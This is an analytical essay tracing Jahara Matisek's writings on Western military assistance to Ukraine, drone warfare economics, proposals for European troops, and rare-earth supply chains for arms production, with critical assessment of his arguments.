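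The offensive stalled that summer. In June the 47th Mechanized Brigade, which had Western vehicles and training, attacked near Mala Tokmachka and lost 25 tanks and armoured vehicles. In November Matisek and Reno responded with *It's Time to Ukrainify US Military Assistance*, published by the Modern War Institute and based on visits to training sites in Europe and combat zones in Ukraine.

They argued that American trainers were teaching Ukrainians to fight as Americans would, by massing tanks, infantry and artillery to break through. This method depends on control of the air, which Ukraine did not have. Russia had built 800 kilometres of defensive lines, with up to five mines per square metre, and both sides' drones could spot any large gathering of troops. One Ukrainian soldier described asking American instructors for help with small commercial drones and digital maps, but getting basic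 reconnaissance drills instead.

"Ukrainifying" assistance meant letting Ukrainian combat veterans help design the courses, working with the volunteer groups, and training more junior officers. Matisek and Reno held up British instructors as a model because they had rewritten their courses after listening to trainees. The two also asked the Army to assign the job to its 4th Security Force Assistance Brigade, a unit of specialist advisers that had no role in training Ukrainians even though its area included Europe.

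A reader raised some useful objections in a comment below the article. The reader wrote that the US Army was already running courses for junior Ukrainian leaders, and that older Ukrainian soldiers tended to ignore American sergeants. The reader added that the American units that play the enemy in exercises had used commercial drones for almost ten years, but this only partly answers the article, which was about combat experience.

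Matisek and Reno again used the Fabergé egg label, which fits this case poorly. The label describes an army that collapses when its advisers leave. The 47th was badly trained and lost vehicles, but it kept fighting and by the autumn was defending Avdiivka.

It is also unclear how much difference better training could have made. Matisek and Reno wrote that the 47th might have broken through if it had attacked soon after Ukraine's successes in autumn 2022, before Russia had finished its defences. Three months later, in RUSI's *Weathering the Storm*, they and Anthony Tingle wrote that the inability to gather forces unseen had doomed the offensive from the start. If delay was the main cause of the failure, Western governments needed to send weapons sooner, but that and better training would both have helped less if the main cause was constant surveillance.

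### The turn against incrementalism

*Weathering the Storm* opened with a comparison of missile and drone costs and drew on hundreds of interviews. It reversed the previous year's judgement on the pace of aid. Matisek now called American policy "strategic dithering", a phrase he had earlier used about Vietnam, because it did enough to prevent Ukraine's defeat but not enough to help it win. The United States had downgraded the 31 Abrams tanks it sent, fearing that Russia would capture the technology. More than 40 Bradley fighting vehicles had reached the front with bad batteries and poor wiring, and many howitzers had arrived without aiming equipment.

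In November 2024, Matisek, Miklaucic and Reno extended the charge to NATO in *Anti-Strategy in Ukraine*. By "anti-strategy" they meant good intentions with badly flawed planning. They argued that Washington had let Moscow decide what counted as escalation, and they also blamed Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, for obstructing support. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, came to a similar conclusion in a report, blaming a lack of leadership among the allies for aid that let Ukraine survive but not win. It also faulted a policy centred on managing escalation.

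By then the allies had sent tanks and promised F-16 fighters without a Russian nuclear response. Matisek later took this as a sign that Moscow's warnings were bluster, but his earlier view would explain it equally well, since each step was small enough for Russia to tolerate. The complaint about faulty batteries and missing sights is stronger, because avoiding escalation doesn't require sending broken equipment.

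### European troops, but not NATO's

On 26 February 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, refused to rule out sending European troops to Ukraine. Two days later Matisek and Alexander Crowther published an article in favour of EU forces, and in April they made the case again in "European Leaders Should Send Troops to Ukraine", in *World Politics Review*. The fullest version appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 22 April, with the historian Phillips O'Brien as a third author. American aid had stalled in Congress for months, and the three feared that Europe might soon be Ukraine's only backer.

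They listed possible missions in order of increasing risk. European soldiers could repair vehicles and train recruits west of the Dnieper, the river that divides Ukraine. They could also clear mines and shoot down missiles and drones there. They could guard the Black Sea coast and the borders with Belarus and Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, which would free more than 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers for the front. In the riskiest mission, they could defend territory west of the river, including the port of Odesa, and fire on Russian troops who advanced on it.

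The argument was that this would not widen the war, because Russian aircraft launched their missiles from Russian or Belarusian airspace and European air defence crews would therefore rarely kill a Russian pilot. Russia had also lost most of its pre-war army, was too weak to fight several European countries, and had made nuclear threats against many states without acting on them. The troops would serve outside NATO's command and territory, so their deaths would not trigger Article 5, the alliance's promise of mutual defence, and so would not draw in the United States.

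Critics doubted that the separation from NATO would hold. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Judy Asks*, Dempsey (2024) asked a group of experts about sending troops. Liana Fix of the Council on Foreign Relations answered that European soldiers would risk involving NATO whatever "hat" they wore, because a stray Russian missile could set off a direct clash with the United States. Another contributor thought most Europeans were plainly unwilling to send troops, given how other leaders had reacted to Macron. The Spectator asked what would happen when soldiers' bodies came home.

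Fix's objection is the most serious. Article 5 may not cover soldiers in Ukraine, but it covers the bases in Poland or Romania that would supply them, and Russia would have reason to strike those bases. The proposal also rests on two claims that are hard to reconcile, that Russia's army is too worn out to escalate against Europe and that a victory in Ukraine would leave it ready to threaten Poland and the Baltic states. Both could be true if Russia had years to rebuild, but then the case for accepting immediate risk is weaker than the article suggests.

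European governments did not send troops to relieve Ukrainian soldiers in 2024. After President Donald Trump began trying to settle the war in 2025, European leaders revived the idea in another form. By that April they were promising a "reassurance force" inside Ukraine, according to Posen's *How Europe Can Deter Russia* (2025). In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to deploy troops after a ceasefire. Such a force would deter a new attack, whereas Matisek and his co-authors wanted troops to help Ukraine during the fighting.

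Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, opposes even the later version. He thinks it would wear out Europe's armies, because every unit would be preparing to go to Ukraine, serving there or just back. He would instead build a mobile force that could go wherever Russia attacked.

### Inside the EU's training camps

The European Union was already training Ukrainian soldiers outside Ukraine. Its mission began in November 2022 and had trained more than 52,000 of them by June 2024, compared with about 19,000 for the American programme. Matisek, Reno and the policy analyst Sascha Ostanina watched some of this training near Berlin for *What Does European Union Advising of Ukrainian Troops Mean*, published by the Modern War Institute.

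They saw an eight-man team clear 50 metres of trench, throwing a practice grenade every two or three metres. Instructors recommended ten grenades per man, but an experienced Ukrainian said soldiers at the front were lucky to have two, and that he would not attack without a drone overhead. Trainers who had never fought such a war watched battlefield videos on social media and looked up manuals from the world wars. A Danish officer taught crews to move Leopard tanks quickly, but crews in Ukraine mostly used the tanks as artillery to protect them from drones.

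The Ukrainian side caused problems too. One trainee was an experienced pilot of FPV drones, small craft flown through a live video feed and often used as flying bombs. His superiors had put him on a bus to a course for combat engineers.

Training Ukrainians also reduced European armies' own readiness. A British officer estimated that Britain's land forces had given up as much as 75 per cent of their training and readiness in order to help. Most of the European personnel the team met described a similar sacrifice.

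In October, Chinchilla, Matisek and Reno reported on the mission's other command in Modern War Institute's *The Polish Experiment in Military Advising*. Polish instructors interviewed arriving veterans about which tactics worked and changed the course at once. They said they could create within two weeks any course Ukraine asked for. When airspace rules hindered drone training, they tied the drone to a cord, which usually made the flight legal. French trainers refused to let the team talk to their trainees, so the team's comparison of national methods is incomplete.

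The advisers learned modern warfare from the Ukrainians they were supposed to teach, a result the team called "reverse security force assistance." French advisers, for instance, were using what they had learned to write new doctrine for infantry and drones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO* later described the same shift across the alliance.

It is harder to tell whether the courses made Ukrainians better soldiers. British trainers told the team in early 2023 that 70 to 90 per cent of graduates of a three-week course became losses within two to four weeks at the front. Britain extended the course to five weeks as a result, but nobody systematically reported back on how later graduates performed. Ukrainian commanders also split up some battalions that had trained together, which partly wasted their collective training.

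Chinchilla, Matisek and Reno concluded that EU instructors should move into Ukraine and train Ukrainian instructors there. A Polish colonel had told them that training instructors did not work, because Ukraine then sent them to fight. They therefore wanted Kyiv to promise not to send instructors to fight without competent replacements, though an army short of soldiers would find that promise hard to keep. Ukraine has since changed its own training system. Jack Watling, a land warfare analyst at RUSI, wrote in Foreign Affairs in June 2026 that new army corps had taken charge of training the troops they would lead, and that some units had extended basic training from five weeks to eight. He credits the corps with better training and fewer desertions among new soldiers, although more than 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave at the start of 2026.

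### Fewer advisers and six pillars

In May 2025 the Pentagon announced plans to close two of the Army's six security force assistance brigades. Matisek, Anthony Messenger and Curt Belohlavek wrote about the decision that July in an article for the Modern War Institute. The plan conflicted with Matisek's earlier proposals. He had wanted a lasting career path for advisers since the fall of Kabul, and in 2023 he had complained that regular units with little advising experience were training Ukrainians while specialists went unused.

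By spring 2026, Matisek was asking what this activity was meant to achieve. *Beyond Random Acts of Touching* (Matisek and Park, 2026) takes its title from a "No RATS" sign in the offices of a NATO special operations advisory team. RATS stands for "random acts of touching", military slang for aid without a strategy. Francis Park, a retired Army strategist, teaches at the Defense Security Cooperation University, which funded the work. Matisek and Park estimate that Western governments have spent about $780 billion on military assistance since 2000.

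They write about "security cooperation", a broader American term that includes arms sales, officer education and exercises as well as training. They propose six pillars for thinking about it, each with questions that planners should answer before committing money.

| Pillar | What it asks of the donor | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National interest primacy | Name the political effect it wants, and don't continue aid out of habit or under lobbying pressure | American aid to Israel, which domestic support partly shields from changes in the region |
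| Historical, political and cultural context | Fit the programme to the partner's threats and society | Tank-and-artillery manoeuvres are of little use against jungle insurgents |
| Competitive strategic advantage | Use aid to strengthen allies and raise costs for rivals | Aid to Ukraine, which weakens Russia without Western troops in combat |
| Coalition combat capability | Make sure partners can fight alongside its own forces | NATO's common standards and shared F-35 fighters |
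| Policy-strategy alignment | Tie each activity to a political goal, even a modest one | Afghan units learned tactics while corruption went unsolved |
| Long-term sustainability | Build forces that the partner can pay, supply and manage alone | Iraq and Afghanistan, where combat units grew faster than the ministries behind them |

To put the pillars into practice, Matisek and Park want diplomats to lead in setting written political goals. They also call for a specialist career for advisers, more education in languages and cultures, and evaluations that measure political results instead of counting trained soldiers. They argue that donors should be ready to cut aid that fails, and to use pressure as well as reassurance. On pressure they cite Metz, whose criticism of advisers who rely on persuasion alone goes further than Matisek's early work.

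The six pillars are sensible as a checklist of things planners forget, although Matisek and Park reject the word "checklist" and admit that the pillars do not yet amount to a general theory. They provide no way to choose when two pillars conflict, as the article's own treatment of Ukraine shows. Under the third pillar, the aid is a success because it drains Russia at little risk to the West. Elsewhere, the article presents the same aid as an example of "anti-strategy", because fear of escalation kept Ukraine from getting what it needed to win. A donor that puts its own interests first, as the first pillar requires, could reasonably accept that outcome.

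## Drones, supply chains and the move to Northern Command, 2023 to 2026

Matisek began writing about drones as a sceptic, years before he recommended them to Ukraine. He was then writing mostly about large aircraft such as the American MQ-9, which a crew flew by remote control to watch insurgents and sometimes bomb them.

### Early doubts

In *Drones and Airpower*, written at the start of his doctorate, Matisek (2015) compared drone strikes to antibiotics. Overprescribing antibiotics helps breed resistant bacteria, and he argued that a government that relies on air strikes similarly ends up facing insurgents who have learned to avoid them. Islamic State fighters had taken the Iraqi city of Ramadi during a sandstorm, which hid them from the air. Insurgents who controlled a town could also persuade its people that a precise strike had been indiscriminate. He accepted that drones were valuable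 for reconnaissance and for helping troops already in a fight, but suspected that only ground forces could drive insurgents out for good.

He cited a rise in terrorist incidents in Pakistan from 43 in 2002 to 1,933 in 2013, but this does not show what effect the drone strikes had, because the United States sent drones to places where violence was already a problem. He also wrote that air strikes could not kill Islamic State fighters as fast as the group recruited them. Yet he cited estimates of more than 10,000 killed in a nine-month campaign, or about 1,100 a month, compared with roughly 1,000 recruits a month.

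Two years later, Matisek (2017) advised the Air Force to accept the word "drone" and explain that people controlled these aircraft. Air Force leaders preferred "remotely piloted aircraft" because "drone" suggested a robot that decides for itself whom to kill. Matisek thought they had already lost the argument. He searched Google Scholar for each term alongside the word "military" and found many more results for "drone". By his account, more than 90 countries operated military drones, all of which needed a human to fly them and release any weapons. He saw little difference between a strike by an MQ-9 drone and one by an F-16 fighter, except that the MQ-9 could stay over a target for almost 27 hours and the fighter for about one.

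He also distinguished drones from cruise missiles on the grounds that a drone's crew expects to get it back. The war in Ukraine made that distinction obsolete, since an FPV drone carrying explosives usually destroys itself. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) instead distinguishes long-range drones from cruise missiles by the operator's ability to watch an area through the drone's camera and choose a new target in flight.

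### What a tank costs to destroy

In May 2023, the Wall Street Journal published an essay by Matisek and Reno that the U.S. Naval War College lists as "Ukraine Can Point the Pentagon Toward a New Way of War". In earlier articles, Matisek had examined how well American drones worked against insurgents. Now he wanted the American military to learn from a poorer army fighting a stronger one, the idea behind his later call to "Ukrainify" assistance.

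In February 2024, Matisek, Reno and Tingle compared the prices of missiles and drones in *Weathering the Storm*, an article for RUSI. They wrote that a Javelin anti-tank missile cost almost $200,000, while an average battlefield drone, with better sensors and other modifications, cost about $2,000 and was "equally effective under most circumstances".

The argument holds without that last claim. The average cost of destroying a tank is the price of the weapon divided by the chance that one shot succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that a $200,000 Javelin succeeds four times in five. Destroying each tank then takes $250,000 worth of missiles on average. If a drone hit does the same damage, $2,000 drones cost the same per tank when only one in 125 succeeds, which is one hundredth of the missile's success rate. If one drone in ten succeeds, the cost per tank falls to $20,000.

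The break-even rate depends on the assumption of equal damage. If it took five drone hits to destroy a tank, drones would need a success rate of 4 per cent to break even. That is still low, so the comparison holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about drones.

The cost comparison doesn't easily account for time or crews. At the break-even rate, a crew would fly 125 missions for each tank. If each mission took fifteen minutes, that would be more than 31 hours of flying, and a soldier facing an approaching tank needs something that works at once. Crews are also scarce. A Ukrainian who hunted Russian drone operators, work he called "killing smart Russians", told Matisek's team that the drone was cheap but the pilot took months to train.

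Results can also vary along the front because of jamming. An FPV pilot steers by a radio link, and a drone that loses the link usually misses. The team reported that Russian jamming was already making most of Ukraine's Western guided artillery shells ineffective and cutting communications between units. Russia was also limiting the supply of drones by firing missiles at the factories that made them.

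The enemy also adapts, so any cost comparison goes out of date. A Ukrainian colonel told one of the three authors that the Turkish TB2, a $5 million drone, had worked very well early in the war until the Russians learned to counter it. Ukrainians were using fewer Javelins as well, because Russian tank crews had changed their tactics.

Ukraine has since applied the same logic to defence. According to the Modern War Institute's *Beyond FPVs*, it uses small interceptor drones that mostly cost between $2,000 and $5,000 and collide with incoming drones or explode near them. They are cost-effective against an attack drone that costs ten times as much, but not against a $2,000 FPV. The article recommends that the United States keep investing in expensive long-range weapons while it learns to make cheap ones in quantity. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO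 (Part Three)* likewise finds that artillery remains useful, although inexpensive drones increasingly threaten tanks.

### Drones that choose their own targets

In the same article, Matisek, Reno and Tingle wrote that breaking the stalemate would take at least 10,000 autonomous air, land and sea drones a week, with sensors and artificial intelligence. These drones would be "unjammable" because they would decide for themselves "who and what to target". At $2,000 each, 10,000 drones a week would cost about $1 billion a year, a small sum compared with the more than $100 billion in military aid that the three cited. Ground and sea vehicles with good sensors would probably cost much more.

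In 2017 Matisek had wanted the Air Force to reassure people that a human controlled every drone. Now he wanted drones to choose targets without a human, because the Russians could jam the radio link to the operator. This would remove that weakness but not necessarily make the drones "unjammable". They might still depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam, and smoke or decoys could mislead their cameras.

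The three expected ethical objections and replied that Russia was trying to build such weapons too. If Russia mastered them first, they wrote, Ukrainians would lose the war, and "ivory-tower moral hubris" in Western capitals and universities would share the blame. Their reply does not address what happens when the software mistakes a civilian for a soldier, or a Ukrainian for a Russian. The second mistake would be a serious military problem in the trench assaults they wanted the drones for, because the two armies fight there at close range.

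### Training for the wrong war

Matisek wrote about training Ukrainians again in August 2025, with Tingle and Joshua Hood, an Air Force intelligence officer and doctoral student at Northwestern. In *Learn or Lose*, published by the Modern War Institute, they argued that NATO countries were preparing Ukrainians for idealised battles instead of the drone-heavy war of attrition Ukraine was fighting. They drew on their work in Ukraine, on training they had watched in Germany in the EU's programme and the American one at Grafenwoehr, and on internal reports from the American-led headquarters that managed aid to Ukraine.

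The article is about military adaptation, or how armed forces change their equipment, tactics, training and organisation in response to an enemy during a war. By its account, conditions at the front changed every two to six weeks, faster than NATO could revise a course. Soldiers walked long distances to their positions under constant threat from drones, some of which trailed a fibre-optic cable that made them immune to radio jamming. A wounded soldier might wait up to a week for evacuation, and then leave by motorbike. Ukrainians wanted to learn how to counter drones, dig deeper bunkers and treat casualties who could not reach a hospital.

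In the classrooms, German-led instructors taught brigade staffs a formal planning sequence that assumed more time and fuller staffs than most Ukrainian brigades had. One brigade commander thanked his trainers but said, "we plan our fights in three hours, not three days." The German colonel who ran the staff training used a Cold War scenario for his wargame and refused to add drones. Ukrainian soldiers would not use a command post called Building 200 because their army uses that number for the dead. The German instructors dismissed the concern.

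Instructors from the Pennsylvania National Guard had different difficulties. Their software was outdated, their manuals were poorly translated, and they had to borrow equipment from other units. Ukrainian trainees "ripped up" the instructors' drone course because it did not match their own experience. The instructors redesigned it with the Ukrainians' help, and a new National Guard rotation from Tennessee demonstrated the revised course in June 2025.

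That episode is the article's best evidence, because trainers changed a course after hearing from people who had used the skills. But trainers seldom learned how their students did in combat, unless an instructor kept in touch through the messaging app Signal. They judged students by how they did in class, and new polling tools mostly measured whether students had liked the course.

Hood, Matisek and Tingle's remedy was "reverse advising", an organised form of what Matisek had already seen in Germany and Poland, where trainers learned from their trainees. They proposed the following changes:

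- Ukrainian veterans would help design courses, and instructors would teach with Kropyva and Delta, the planning software Ukrainians use in the field.
- NATO would collect reports from Ukrainian units and turn them into new lessons within weeks.
- NATO's Allied Command Transformation and its new joint training centre with Ukraine would write the results into the alliance's own doctrine.

The lack of feedback also weakens their case. If nobody tracks what graduates do at the front, nobody can show that the formal courses fail there, and the evidence is limited to interviews and a few striking scenes. Matisek had also changed his mind about staff planning without explaining why. Eighteen months earlier, in *Weathering the Storm*, he and his co-authors had complained that Ukraine lacked properly trained staff officers and suggested teaching more of them the US Army's formal planning method.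 The newer article calls this a dilemma between professional standards and improvisation, but focuses mostly on the harm done by too much formality. An army coordinating many brigades over a long front will need some professional standards.

This was one of the last products of the Minerva project on armies in weak states. According to an author's note, the project had paid for the fieldwork "until it was DOGE'd in March 2025", a reference to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Matisek had by then shared in more than $1.2 million of research funding, according to the Payne Institute for Public Policy.

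### Does NATO face the same war?

*Learn or Lose* argues that Ukrainians need training for the war they are in, which is hard to dispute. It also argues that NATO's own armies should change because the alliance's next war will probably look like Ukraine's, and that claim needs separate evidence.

Hedgehog, a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, supports the second claim. According to a Modern War Institute article, a small Ukrainian-led team with about thirty drones and an AI-powered battle management system simulated the destruction of two NATO battalions in one day. The result shows how exposed the battalions were, but not how many real drones would have destroyed their targets. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, published in The Defence Horizon Journal, also blames conservative doctrine and old training systems for slow change in NATO and EU forces. It warns that dependence on drones brings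 weaknesses, including vulnerability to jamming and officers overwhelmed by information.

Germany has begun to do something close to what the three proposed. In February 2026 it agreed with Ukraine that Ukrainian instructors would teach at German army schools, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Military Trainers to Help Prepare German Army for Possible Russian Attack*. Nothing suggests that their article led to the agreement, but the German army evidently also concluded that it should learn from Ukrainians.

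The main reason for caution is that NATO has far stronger air forces than Ukraine, so some of the American methods that failed there might work for the alliance, at least where it could suppress Russian air defences.

Ukrainians also have not given up on combined arms, the practice of using infantry, armour, artillery and other forces together so that each protects the others. Jack Watling writes in RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Ukrainian forces have begun to develop new forms of it that include the new technology, and that NATO armies should study them. On this view, drones add to older weapons rather than replace them, so instructors who teach combined arms are teaching a useful subject, even if their version is out of date.

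The fighting in 2026 strengthened the case for drones, but not for cheap drones alone. The Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine's New Air-Power Paradigm* reported that Ukraine had more short-range drones at the front than Russia. It also reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found in May that Ukraine was retaking more ground than it lost for the first time since 2023. The newspaper gave equal weight to medium- and long-range strikes, which forced Russia to choose what its air defences would protect.

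That August, the Breaking Defense opinion article *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war* (2026) argued that foreign visitors should study Ukraine's ability to adapt instead of asking which drone is best. *Learn or Lose* had made nearly the same point a year earlier. This part of Matisek's argument depends least on the next war resembling the war in Ukraine.

### Rare earths and arms factories

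In 2025, Matisek began writing about drone supply chains through his fellowship at the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines. An army that expects to lose thousands of drones a week needs factories that can replace them, and those factories need materials. His main co-authors were Morgan Bazilian, the institute's director, and the researcher Macdonald Amoah.

In July 2025, the three wrote for the Modern War Institute about the export controls China imposed that April on seven of the seventeen rare earth elements. China refines most of the world's supply, and the controls require exporters to get a government licence before shipping. Manufacturers use small amounts of these metals in magnets, lasers and electronics. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Such magnets drive electric motors and move the steering fins of guided missiles.

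Beijing can therefore slow a foreign arms factory without banning anything, by delaying licences. The factory can use up its stocks or look for another supplier, but few exist and a new refinery takes years to build. The same dependence affects cheap drones. A quadcopter has four motors, so building 10,000 a week would require 40,000 motors, each with rare earth magnets. The main rare earth in those magnets is neodymium, which was not one of the seven, but China dominates its supply too. A drone's $2,000 price thus depends partly on trade with China, which the United States regards as its chief military rival.

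*Materiel for Minerals*, a New Lines Institute paper from Matisek's last months at the Naval War College, proposes that the United States use security assistance, his older subject, to secure its supply chains. The idea is attractive because Washington already gives weapons and training to many governments and could ask for something concrete in return.

Matisek's own research suggests that a ruler might divert the weapons to loyal followers, and Washington would find it hard to punish a ruler whose mines it needs. The United States might then get its metals but pay for another Fabergé egg army. The bargain would be safer with well-governed mining countries such as Australia and Canada, but they need American aid less.

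### Northern Command

In 2025 Matisek moved to Northern Command's headquarters in Colorado Springs, the city where he had taught cadets. He directs a command centre there whose staff monitor events around the clock and pass on warnings and orders.

The new job fits some of his earlier writing that had little to do with Ukraine. In a piece for a 2019 Pentagon study, he asked whether American infrastructure was "ripe for attack". In a 2024 book chapter, he and Phil Brown asked whether an enemy would let American troops get from their bases to the ports in a crisis. He and Burke had also written since 2019 about the Arctic, and the northern approaches to the United States are one of the command's main concerns. In another 2019 article, he and Burke criticised the use of executive orders and troops to deal with the Mexican border, where Northern Command has led the military's mission since January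 2025.

In February 2026, after the move, Matisek published "Logistics Left of Boom" with Amoah and Bazilian through the Modern War Institute. The paper covers how adversaries could threaten the American defence industry before a war begins; "left of boom" is military slang for the time before an attack. This supply chain work was close to Northern Command's task of defending the United States, because many of the factories at risk are there.

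His author biographies changed with his interests. *Materiel for Minerals* described him as a writer on "warfare, strategy, and security assistance" with over 100 articles. Two later biographies, RUSI's *Lieutenant Colonel Jahara Matisek* and Just Security's *Lt. Col. Jahara Matisek*, credit him with 200 articles and list the defence industrial base first among his subjects. All three call him the most published officer on active duty.
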